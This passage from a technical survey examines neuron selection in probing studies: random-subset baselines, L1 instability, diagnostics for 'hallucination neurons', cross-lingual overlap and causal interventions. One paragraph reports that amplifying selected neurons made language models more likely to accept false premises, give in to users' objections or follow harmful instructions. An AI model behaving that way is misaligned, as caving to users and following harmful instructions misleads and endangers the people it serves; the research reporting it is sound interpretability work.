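Their measure of diffused redundancy is the share of a layer's neurons that one can discard at random. For a layer *g* with |*g*| neurons, a task *T* and a required share of performance *δ*, it is

> DR(*g*, *T*, *δ*) = 1 − *f*\* / |*g*|

where *f*\* is the smallest subset size *f* that satisfies

> mean over all subsets *m* of size *f* of [ *T*(*m* ∘ *g*) / *T*(*g*) ] ≥ *δ*

Here *T*(*g*) is the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer, and *T*(*m* ∘ *g*) is the accuracy of a new probe on the neurons in *m*. The five draws estimate the mean. In the hundred-neuron example, DR is 0.85 for *δ* = 0.97.

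For a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, a random 20% of the layer's neurons (about 410 of 2,048) gave an accuracy within 5% of the full layer's on CIFAR10. Accuracy also varied little across the five random draws. If a few neurons held most of the information, accuracy would vary widely depending on whether a draw included them. Nanda and colleagues therefore call the redundancy "diffused".

They report DR for six architectures at *δ* = 0.9. Multiplying the remaining share by the width of the layer gives the approximate number of random neurons that each task needs:

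| Model | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 77 |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 115 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 256 | 256 | 51 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 | 205 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 | 102 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 | 819 | 205 |

These counts are coarse because Nanda and colleagues tested only a few sizes. Requiring 90% of full accuracy is also less strict than the 97% used for BERT. Still, on CIFAR10 the six models need about 100 to 205 neurons, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. A high percentage of dispensable neurons may therefore reflect the layer's width more than how it encodes the classes. The same caution applies to percentages of BERT's 9,984 neurons.

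The fraction of the layer needed depends heavily on the task. ResNet50 needs a tenth of its layer for CIFAR10 but four fifths for Flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons, which fits the higher counts for CIFAR100 and Flowers in every model.

### Why almost any subset works

One explanation for these results is that a random subset captures most of the variation in the layer. To test this, Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The first *k* components retain as much variance as any *k* directions can. Probes on random neurons did worse than probes on the same number of top components until the subset reached about 20% of the layer's size, after which the two were close. Probes on the components with the least variance did much worse than probes on random neurons.

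Random subsets also resemble one another. Nanda and colleagues compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Two random subsets, each with 20% of ResNet50's neurons, had a CKA of about 0.8. CKA barely changed between sets of images, but probe accuracy on small subsets changed a great deal, so high similarity to the full layer doesn't guarantee that a subset is large enough for a given task.

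In the image models, random neurons did significantly better than random projections of the same size. A random projection produces *k* new inputs, each a mixture of all the neurons with random weights. This result is less expected because, in the hundred-neuron example, 15 such mixtures would retain on average as much of the class difference as 15 neurons do.

This could mean that individual neurons in these layers are better units for a probe than arbitrary mixtures of them. It could also be an artefact of how the probes were trained. Nanda and colleagues used the same learning rate and schedule for all their probes. Mixing the neurons changes the scale of the inputs and the correlations between them, which can slow training.

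### Width and training

In ResNet50, redundancy of this kind depends on having a wide layer. Nanda and colleagues compared the usual version with versions pretrained with fewer neurons in the penultimate layer. The narrower the layer, the smaller the share of neurons a probe could do without. With eight neurons, probes needed more than 90% of them, which means all eight.

Models pretrained on the larger ImageNet21k dataset had more diffused redundancy than the same architectures pretrained on ImageNet1k. Models with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, also had more diffused redundancy.

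Two other training methods, dropout and DeCov, had almost no effect, although Nanda and colleagues expected them to increase redundancy. Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, so the network can't rely on any particular one. DeCov penalizes correlations between neurons. The researchers tested eight models with dropout, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, and one with DeCov. The curves for all nine looked much the same.

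The DeCov result is consistent with the hundred-neuron example, where weakly correlated neurons are still highly redundant for the task. Nanda and colleagues conjecture that diffused redundancy may be inevitable in any sufficiently wide layer, but their evidence supports this for only one architecture, ResNet50, trained to classify photographs.

They also tested Matryoshka Representation Learning, which trains a network so that the first 8 neurons of a layer work well by themselves, as do the first 16, the first 32 and so on. These neurons did better than random ones at very small sizes, but random neurons, even from models trained without this method, soon caught up as the subsets grew.

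### Which classes lose accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes. Nanda and colleagues measured inequality between classes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes have the same accuracy and rises as their accuracies diverge. The coefficient increased in every model and on every dataset as neurons were dropped. A few classes lost much of their accuracy while others lost little, and with very few neurons the probes gave nearly the same answer for every image. Where the overall loss was larger, accuracy tended to be slightly more unequal across classes in the Matryoshka model than in the others.

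The BERT results may have the same problem. The 97% standard lets part-of-speech accuracy fall by 2.9 points. If a tag that applies to 1% of words went from always right to always wrong, accuracy would fall by one point, so a subset could meet the standard while mislabeling every word with either of two such tags. Accuracy for each tag, alongside the average, would show whether this happens.

Nanda and colleagues' findings are evidence mainly about vision. Their models learned from labelled photographs, and the probes classified objects in other photographs, which is close to what the penultimate layer was trained for. Language models learn to predict words, and a probe for grammar or truthfulness tests for a property that was never labelled in training.

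### Random neurons in language models

Two studies from 2026 include random baselines for language models. Both test whether feed-forward neurons at the last token of the prompt can predict whether the model will give a false answer, called a hallucination.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked the neurons of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 8,000 prompts about simple facts, half of which the model answered correctly. A neuron's score is the difference between its average values before true and false answers, multiplied by the length of the vector through which it writes to the residual stream. The value averaged is the neuron's output minus the input to its gate, the part of the feed-forward block that controls how much of a signal passes. They then trained linear probes with the chosen neurons on two other sets of questions, TriviaQA and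 TruthfulQA, the second of which contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

The random sets were layer-matched, so if the selected set had three neurons from layer 20, each random set did too. This tests whether the ranking does more than identify good layers. For each of seven sizes, from 4 to 256 neurons, the baseline is the average result of 250 random sets. The table shows where the selected neurons beat that average.

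| Model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All sizes | Up to 64 neurons |
| Llama-3-8B | All sizes | Up to 128 neurons, by a little |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All sizes | None |

The ranking's advantage over random neurons was clearest in the smallest sets, especially on TriviaQA. Part of that advantage may come from how the linear probes were trained. Derogar Odolou and colleagues didn't rescale the probes' inputs, so the penalty on large weights worked against neurons with small values, and the ranking favours neurons with large values.

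With much larger sets, the advantage disappeared. In a separate test on the factual prompts they had used for ranking, Derogar Odolou and colleagues selected as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, which is 4,096 for Mistral and Llama and 3,584 for Qwen. They compared these with 50 random draws from all layers, without matching. The scores are AUROC:

| Probe input | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
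|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-ranked neurons with high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Final-layer residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

At this size, random neurons were slightly better than selected ones in all three models. The ranking does separate useful neurons from useless ones, since the lowest-ranked neurons were barely better than chance. Comparing only the top and bottom of the ranking would therefore make it look very effective, and would miss that it has no advantage over random selection.

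A likely reason is that many of the top-ranked neurons are redundant. The score assesses each neuron separately, and most of the selected neurons came from the upper layers, where Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect that many carry overlapping information. Random draws include weaker neurons but cover all the layers, and when thousands of neurons are combined, variety may matter more than individual strength.

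Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar pattern within single layers. They tested three medical language models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. In each model, they took the layer with the best probe and ranked its neurons by how well each one alone separated true from false answers. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and the difference was gone by about 300 neurons.

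In all four models, 500 random neurons also beat the complete layer, with AUROC gains ranging from 0.007 for Meditron-7B to 0.044 for Llama. As with BERT, a subset can outperform the full set. Performance peaked between about 300 and 750 neurons and then declined, probably because of overfitting.

Vankadaru and colleagues found that random projections also kept most of the detector's performance, unlike in the image models. The studies differ in too many ways to tell what caused this contrast, but the result suggests that the signal in these language models doesn't depend much on using individual neurons as inputs.

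Both language-model studies concern a single yes-or-no label. Antverg and Belinkov studied grammatical labels in M-BERT and found that selecting neurons by ranking beat selecting them at random, on average, with up to 150 neurons. The size at which random sets catch up therefore probably varies by task.

### Removing half of a text embedding

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested random subsets on many more tasks, using text embeddings. A text embedding here is one vector for a whole text, from a model trained to give related texts similar vectors. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, they removed random coordinates from the embeddings of six models, with ten random draws for each subset size. They used the shortened embeddings for 12 classification tasks and 14 retrieval tasks, which rank documents by how similar their vectors are to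 a query's.

After a random half of the coordinates was removed, the six models kept between 95.4% and 98.2% of their original performance on classification and between 87.3% and 99.6% on retrieval. The paper's summary puts the loss below 10%, but one model, Contriever, lost 12.7% on retrieval. Reducing the embeddings to half their size with PCA worked better than random removal for all six models on classification and for four of the six on retrieval. So choosing directions carefully still helped at this size, though usually by less than five points.

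*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) also finds that the effect of shortening embeddings depends on the task. Classification was the least sensitive. Retrieval and sentence similarity were more sensitive, although one model lost only about 1.5 points on retrieval with only 14% of its coordinates kept. Retrieval has to rank many similar documents correctly, which takes more information than separating a few groups.

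Takeshita and colleagues tested whether correlated coordinates explain the small losses. They trained T5 to produce embeddings and saved copies during training. As training continued, correlations between coordinates weakened, but the share of performance kept after halving the number of coordinates stayed about the same. They concluded that correlation isn't the cause. The test is weak because the average correlation stayed near 0.09 throughout, but the hundred-neuron example shows that their conclusion is possible.

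They also propose that a random half does well because it contains both helpful and harmful coordinates, whose effects partly cancel. When they removed one coordinate at a time, performance often went up. In the model E5-large, this happened for 430 of 1,024 coordinates on the classification tasks. But each removal changed the average score by less than 0.001, and some changes that small will be positive by chance. A random half can also do well when there are no harmful coordinates. In the hundred-neuron example, every neuron helps, and a random half still gives an accuracy of 99.98%.

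Removing random dimensions from an embedding is more like probing than like damaging a language model. Takeshita and colleagues also removed the first or last half of the final hidden vector in two text-generating models, along with the matching part of the matrix that converts it into scores for the next token, without retraining. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen 2.5 7B lost about one point and Llama 3.1 8B about ten. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama fell from 76.4% to about 1%. Solving these problems takes many tokens in a row, so small errors can accumulate.

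On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the halved models all scored exactly 50.07%. Declining to answer every question gives the same score, because 5,945 of the test's 11,873 development questions have no answer. The halved models therefore did no better than this trivial baseline, even though they seemed to keep at least 96% of their performance.

### Where selection stops mattering

Selection can help only if some neurons are more useful than others, and even then its advantage shrinks as the subset grows. Suppose ten of the hundred neurons each separate the classes by one standard deviation, and the other ninety by 0.3. A probe on the ten strong neurons is right 94% of the time. A typical random set of ten has one strong neuron and nine weak ones, and reaches 75%. With 50 neurons, the best set reaches 97% and a typical random one 93%, because the random set now has five strong neurons and the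 combined signal of 45 weak ones. Keeping 97% of full-set accuracy takes 25 selected neurons or about 63 random ones.

In the hallucination studies, selection mattered most below about 50 neurons and often made no difference beyond a few hundred. If the same holds for BERT, random sets would do about as well as the 790 or more neurons that clustering kept for each task. It is harder to judge whether random sets would match the 280 to 750 neurons selected for word-level tasks, because these tasks have between 22 and 1,272 labels, and the Flowers results show that a task with many classes can need most of a layer when neurons are chosen at random.

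The sentence-level subsets have 10 to 90 neurons, a range where selected neurons usually beat random ones. But fine-tuning may have made so many neurons in the last layers informative that almost any ten of them would work as well. For QQP, ten random neurons from all thirteen layers would be too weak a comparison, since most would come from layers where the answer isn't yet readable. Ten random neurons from layer 12 would test whether the ranking found unusually informative neurons or only the right layer.

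## Do repeated searches find the same neurons?

When many subsets can preserve a probe's accuracy, a search returns just one, and a small change in the training data may make it return another. In the hundred-neuron example, any 15 neurons were enough. Two random sets of 15 share only 2.25 neurons on average, yet probes on them are equally accurate.

The usual measure of agreement between two selections is Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten neurons with eight in common have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67.

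### Two nearly identical neurons

Suppose two neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation *ρ* is 0.99. A linear probe predicts a label, also with variance 1, by minimizing half the mean squared error plus a penalty. Squared error is easier to solve by hand than logistic regression, and the penalties act in much the same way for both. The L1 penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, and the L2 penalty is 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights.

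Let *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> be the neurons' correlations with the label, with *r*<sub>1</sub> the larger. If the L1 probe uses only neuron 1, the best weight is *r*<sub>1</sub> − 0.1. Adding neuron 2 then improves the result only if

> *r*<sub>2</sub> − 0.1 > *ρ* (*r*<sub>1</sub> − 0.1)

With correlations of 0.60 and 0.59, the left side is 0.490 and the right side 0.495, so neuron 2 gets no weight. If a second sample of data reverses the two correlations, neuron 1 gets no weight instead.

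| Penalty | Weights in sample 1 | Weights in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0.50 |
| L2 | 0.25 and 0.23 | 0.23 and 0.25 |

The L1 probe predicts equally well in both samples, but its two selections have a Jaccard similarity of 0. The L2 probe hardly changes.

If the two neurons are equally informative, chance alone makes the L1 probe drop one of them in about half of samples of 200 examples. At a correlation of 0.999, the share rises to about 84%. The more alike two neurons are, the more likely the probe is to keep only one, and the less reason there is to prefer that one to the other.

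Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that adding an L2 penalty to an L1 penalty keeps the weights of near-copies close together. They call this combination, which the ranking method applied to BERT also uses, the elastic net. For two inputs whose weights have the same sign, they show that

> |*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>| / Σ|*y*| ≤ √(2(1 − *ρ*)) / *λ*<sub>2</sub>

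where *y* stands for the labels and *λ*<sub>2</sub> for the strength of the L2 penalty. The bound shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1.

### One sufficient subset or every informative neuron

This instability doesn't matter for building a fast classifier, which needs only one sufficient subset and can use either of the two neurons. It does matter for learning where a model represents a property, because that requires finding every informative neuron, and an L1 probe will leave some out.

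Zou and Hastie simulated a case with 40 inputs, of which 15 were useful and formed three groups of five near-copies. The other 25 were noise. In the median run, the L1 penalty alone selected 11 inputs and the elastic net selected 16, close to the 15 that an ideal method would find. The elastic net's median prediction error was also about a quarter lower, so leaving out near-copies can also reduce accuracy. Near-copies can help average out noise, as Guyon and Elisseeff's example of two noisy inputs showed.

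### The claim about hallucination neurons

The distinction matters when researchers attribute a behaviour to particular neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons can predict whether its answer to a factual question is false. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times.

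Gao and colleagues scored each neuron by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, divided by the length of the whole feed-forward block's output. They used an L1-penalized probe on these scores to select neurons, then kept those with positive weights, whose activity predicts a false answer, and called them H-Neurons. Gemma 3 4B has about 35 H-Neurons among its 348,160 feed-forward neurons. A probe on these correctly classified 76.9% of new TriviaQA answers, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons.

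Gao and colleagues also multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections or follow harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply.

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They ran it separately on two sets of general questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and one set of biomedical questions, BioASQ. The search selected 4 to 10 neurons in Gemma and 2 to 7 in MedGemma, even though they counted both positive and negative weights. The sets may be smaller because Cavus and colleagues fixed the penalty's strength, whereas Gao and colleagues tuned it.

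Cavus and colleagues report stronger detection than the original study on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison mixes two measures. Their figure is AUROC minus 0.5, and the original one is the gain in accuracy over random neurons. A fairer comparison uses only Gemma probes trained on TriviaQA and measures balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false answers:

| Test questions | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
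|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |

The two studies prepared their test answers differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Both found that a few dozen neurons or fewer can predict false answers well above chance.

### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues propose five tests of whether a selection identifies particular neurons or only one of many workable sets. They describe the tests' cutoffs as rules of thumb.

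| Diagnostic | What it measures | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| D1: correlation | Each selected neuron's highest absolute correlation with an unselected neuron | Above 0.7 for more than about 30% of the selected neurons |
| D2: bootstrap stability | Mean Jaccard similarity between selections from at least five resampled training sets | Below 0.7 |
| D3: L1 against L2 | Share of the selected neurons that also rank at the top by L2 weight, in a set of the same size | Below 50% |
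| D4: control intervention | Effect of scaling the selected neurons, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No effect beyond that of the random neurons |
| D5: overlap | Jaccard similarity between selections from different datasets or models | At or near 0 |

A bootstrap resample is a new training set of the same size, drawn from the original with replacement. Some examples appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.

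Gemma's results on the first three diagnostics were as follows:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | D1: correlated above 0.7 | D2: Jaccard similarity | D3: also top by L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

All nine results miss the cutoffs, though BioASQ's similarity of 0.69 misses only narrowly. Between two sets of equal size, a similarity of 0.47 means that about 64% of the neurons are the same, and 0.69 means about 82%. Random selection from so many candidates would give almost no overlap, so the procedure does often find the same neurons. However, the measure is coarse for sets of four, where replacing one neuron lowers it from 1 to 0.6.

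The TriviaQA row comes from a second run. The main run selected nine neurons instead of ten. On NQ-Open, the probe's AUROC was 0.628 in one run and 0.702 in another, a difference that Cavus and colleagues attribute to variation in the selection.

The correlations are weaker evidence of interchangeable neurons than they seem. At a correlation of 0.7, two neurons share only 49% of their variance, and the shared part may not be what predicts false answers. The scoring method may also inflate the correlations. All scores in a layer have the same denominator, the length of the block's output, so they rise together when that length is small, even if the neurons' activations are unrelated.

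Low correlations wouldn't prove that a selection is unique, either. The hundred-neuron example would pass D1, since no pair in it has a correlation above 0.2. A more direct test would be to remove the selected neurons from the candidates, repeat the search and compare the new probe's accuracy with the original's.

Groups of similar neurons could explain the disagreement between L1 and L2, because the L2 penalty splits the weight among near-copies and so lowers their rank.

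### Intervening on the selected neurons

For D4, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero while the model answered 500 questions, and repeated this with five random seeds.

| | Gemma on TriviaQA | MedGemma on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons, same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

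Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 points in MedGemma. Both drops are statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones, but they tested the drops against no intervention, not against zeroing random neurons. Zeroing random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the drop from zeroing the selected ones. In MedGemma it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than zeroing the selected neurons produced.

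It is also unclear why switching these neurons off lowered accuracy. If they simply caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. The scoring may hide part of the effect because it counts refusals as wrong answers, so a model that guessed less and declined more would appear less accurate. Some of the neurons may also have had negative weights, meaning their activity pointed to correct answers. Cavus and colleagues didn't test the models' general abilities afterwards and say that general damage could explain the drop.

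### A more stable selection in BERT

L1 selection gave steadier results in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, a search for neurons that distinguish human-written from machine-written text. The probes used the [CLS] vector after each of BERT's 12 layers, a total of 9,216 layer-output neurons, and BERT was not fine-tuned for the task. The dataset for each of six text generators had 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans.

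The experiment split the texts into five parts and trained on four at a time, with three random seeds, giving 15 selections per generator. A neuron counts as stable if at least 12 of the 15 selections include it.

| Generator | Stable neurons | Mean Jaccard similarity | Accuracy, all neurons | Accuracy, stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 0.76 | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-2 | 60 | 0.67 | 95.9% | 91.3% |
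| MPT | 52 | 0.74 | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Mistral | 45 | 0.72 | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| LLaMA | 48 | 0.76 | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Cohere | 62 | 0.75 | 90.5% | 86.5% |

The similarities are for the 15 individual selections, which contained 58 to 85 neurons on average, not for the stable sets. The stable sets meet the 2020 study's 97% standard for GPT-4, MPT and LLaMA but fall slightly short for the other three. The values in the last column may be a little too high because texts in each test part had already been used to select neurons in other rounds.

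These neurons are stable without being irreplaceable. When the experiment replaced the selected neurons' values with their averages, the probe on all 9,216 neurons lost at most 0.11 points of accuracy for five generators and 1.06 points for Cohere. (Swapping in values from another text changed the probe's predictions more often than the same swap with random neurons.)

Repeated searches can select the same neurons even when substitutes exist, if there is enough data to detect small differences between the candidates. Suppose the two near-identical neurons have true correlations of 0.60 and 0.59 with the label. In samples of 200 examples, the order of their measured correlations reverses about one time in ten. With 6,000 examples, the size of each training set here, it almost never reverses, so the L1 probe selects neuron 1 every time, although neuron 2 would be nearly as good.

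The paper's other selection rule, the AUC cutoffs described earlier, selects sets of BERT neurons whose Jaccard similarity to the L1 sets is only 0.05 to 0.19. The paper concludes that the two rules select largely different neurons, but the sets also differ greatly in size, which limits how similar they can be. For MPT, the AUC rule keeps 784 neurons and the L1 probe keeps 61, so the similarity couldn't exceed 0.08 even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one.

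The average set sizes and similarities imply that about 43 of the 61 L1 neurons for MPT also pass the AUC rule, as do about 64 of 74 for GPT-4, 45 of 64 for LLaMA and 38 of 58 for Mistral. Most L1 neurons fail the rule only for GPT-2, where about 15 of 85 pass, and Cohere, where about 17 of 72 pass.

### Why the two studies differ

The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. The BioASQ similarity of 0.69 lies within BERT's range of 0.67 to 0.76, and GPT-2's similarity of 0.67 is below the diagnostic's cutoff of 0.7. Several differences in method could explain the remaining difference.

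The BERT experiment changed the training data less than bootstrap resampling does. Two of its training sets share 75% of their texts if they come from the same split, and about 80% if they come from different seeds that shuffle the same texts. Two bootstrap resamples share about 63% of their distinct examples, and the repeated examples alter the resamples further.

The BERT experiment also had more data. Cavus and colleagues started with 2,000 questions per dataset and then discarded every question the model answered correctly only some of the time. When the BERT experiment used 2,000 texts at the same penalty strength, similarity was between 0.46 and 0.62, about the same as for Gemma. However, these smaller samples seem to have come from a pool of about 10,000 texts, so two samples of 2,000 share about 20% of their texts, while two samples of 7,500 share 75%. This overlap alone would make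 similarity rise with sample size.

The BERT experiment used the penalty strength and sample size that gave the most stable selections while keeping at least 50 neurons. With a penalty ten times weaker on the same 7,500 texts, similarity dropped to between 0.44 and 0.54. Cavus and colleagues used a single penalty strength. Their probe also had 38 times as many candidate neurons, so there were more chances for neurons to be near-copies of each other.

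A clearer signal might be another reason, since Gemma's selections were most stable on BioASQ, where the probe's AUROC was 0.974. The BERT results don't follow this pattern, because Cohere's texts were the hardest to detect, yet the neurons selected for them were among the most stable. Running the same resampling procedure on both sets of activations, with equal numbers of examples and a tuned penalty, would show whether hallucination neurons are harder to find consistently than text-detection neurons.

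### Different datasets and generators

Two datasets may yield different neurons because the model represents the property differently in each, or only because the selection is unstable. The similarity between repeated searches on one dataset is a baseline for judging the similarity between datasets. In Gemma, searches on TriviaQA and BioASQ select four of the same neurons, a similarity of 0.29. This is low by itself, but it is more than half the similarity of 0.47 between resamples of TriviaQA alone. TriviaQA and NQ-Open have one selected neuron in common, and BioASQ and NQ-Open have none.

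The searches on NQ-Open and BioASQ selected entirely different neurons, yet the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Its balanced accuracy there was only 54.0%, so it ranked answers fairly well, but its cutoff between true and false was wrong for the BioASQ questions.

In BERT, instability is too small to explain the differences between generators. The stable sets for two different generators have a similarity of 0 to 0.24, far below the 0.67 to 0.76 between repeated searches for one generator. The sets for GPT-2 and MPT, the two generators without instruction tuning, share more neurons with each other than with the set for any of the other four.

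The neurons selected for some generators are still useful for others. When one family of generators was left out of both neuron selection and probe training, the probe correctly classified 76.3% to 93.7% of that family's texts. A probe trained the same way on all 9,216 neurons correctly classified 88.6% to 99.7%.

### Overlap across languages

Multilingual models allow a similar comparison, because one can search for the same grammatical property in different languages. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of the 768 neurons in layer 7 of M-BERT. For number (singular or plural), Spanish and French share 70 of these neurons, while two random sets of 100 would share 13 on average.

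That result comes from the Probeless ranking. The ranking by probe weights gives less overlap between languages, and the greedy Gaussian ranking gives almost none. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the lack of overlap may be due to a weakness of the Gaussian method. Another possible explanation is that Probeless tends to put all near-copies of a neuron in the top 100, whereas a greedy search tends to take only one, and small differences in the data can determine which.

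In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to 43 languages, 14 grammatical categories and three multilingual models. They used the latent-variable probe and greedy search to find the 50 most informative neurons in each model's last layer. They kept the training and test vocabularies separate so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing words.

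On average, about 20% of the 50 neurons were the same in two languages, compared with about 7% expected by chance in a layer of 768. The table shows the percentage of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant for four of the categories:

| Category | Language pairs | M-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
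| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Across all 14 categories, about 14% of language pairs in M-BERT, 30% in XLM-R-base and 42% in XLM-R-large had statistically significant overlap. The test is strict because it corrects for thousands of comparisons. Overlap tended to be greater between closely related languages and for languages with more training data, and smaller for categories with many possible values.

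Stańczak and colleagues conclude that multilingual models encode grammar in partly the same neurons across languages. Because their search is greedy, it could select different neurons for two languages that rely on the same group of near-identical neurons, so an overlap of 20% may understate how much the languages have in common. Repeating the search on separate samples of one language would show how much overlap to expect when the underlying neurons are the same.

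## Does the model itself use the selected neurons?

A probe can put weight on any neuron whose activation helps predict the label, but the model's later layers have their own fixed weights and may not use that neuron. To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change some activations partway through the model, run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original.

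### A model with four neurons

Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are". Let *z* be 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, with both equally common. Neurons A, B and C always equal *z*, and neuron D always equals 1. The model computes

> score = D × (A + B)

and chooses "is" if the score is positive and "are" if it is negative. A score of 0 leaves it with no preference.

| Neuron | Accuracy of a probe on this neuron alone | Score with this neuron at zero | Score with all other neurons at zero |
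|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | *z* | 0 |
| B | 100% | *z* | 0 |
| C | 100% | 2*z* | 0 |
| D | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A probe can read the label perfectly from C, but the model never uses C. The model uses A, but A isn't necessary because B alone gives the score the right sign. A is sufficient for a probe but not for the model, because the score is always 0 when D is zero. D is the only necessary neuron, but a probe would rank it last because its value never changes and so carries no information about the subject.

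Whether A is sufficient also depends on the values that replace the other neurons. If we keep A and set the others to their averages, which are 0 for B and C and 1 for D, the score is *z* and the model chooses the right verb. So A is sufficient for this model with averages, but not with zeros.

### Readable information without an effect

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count simple shapes and found mismatches in both directions between which activations affect the model's output and which ones a probe can decode. They used activation patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another and then continues the forward pass. They also trained linear probes to read the count from the same vectors.

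In the last layers, probes decoded the count from the vectors at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those vectors had no effect on the answer. This is expected at the very end of the network, because the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector and the other positions can no longer affect the output. Probes also decoded the count from the [CLS] vector with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

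In the middle layers, the mismatch was reversed: vectors affected the model's answer, but probes could read the count from them only poorly. Copying a shape's vector from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the second image already contained the same shape. The poor probe results are weaker evidence, because a probe can fail for lack of data. The dataset had 1,000 images, so if the probes used the same 75% for training as the model did, each had about 750 examples for 768 inputs. Huang and Chang also patched whole vectors, so their results don't identify individual neurons.

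Some researchers look for unused information by testing a probe on the model's mistakes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream. In one setting with about 50 candidate answers, the probe found the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model chose a wrong one. The paper describes this information as "present but not used".

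*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample to this inference. For illustration, suppose a model always gives answer 1 a score of 5, and gives answer 2 a score of 4 when answer 2 is correct and 1 otherwise. The model always chooses answer 1, and a probe could correct all its mistakes. But the score for answer 2 shows which answer is correct, so the information did reach the model's output and is lost only when the highest-scoring answer is chosen. A fairer test would compare a probe on the internal state with a probe on the scores.

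### Setting neurons to zero or shifting them

Antverg and Belinkov changed the *k* highest-ranked neurons in the output of an M-BERT layer for every word with a given grammatical attribute, such as gender, and then let the remaining layers predict the word.

They compared two ways of changing the neurons. Zeroing sets each selected neuron to 0. Shifting moves it from the average for the word's own class, *z*, towards the average for another class, *z′*:

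> *h<sub>j</sub>* ← *h<sub>j</sub>* + *α<sub>j</sub>* (*q<sub>j</sub>*(*z′*) − *q<sub>j</sub>*(*z*))

Here *q<sub>j</sub>*(*z*) is the same class average as in the Probeless ranking. The factor *α<sub>j</sub>* falls from *β* for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the bottom-ranked one. Antverg and Belinkov tried values of *β* from 1 to 12 and chose 8.

A prediction counts as a success if the new word keeps the original word's lemma (its dictionary form) and changes the attribute. A changed prediction alone isn't enough, because damaging the vector would also change it. If the attribute is tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts. "Make" doesn't count because the tense is the same, and "prepared" doesn't because it is a different verb. The success rate is the share of all predictions that meet this standard. An automatic grammar tool judged the predictions for English, Spanish and French.

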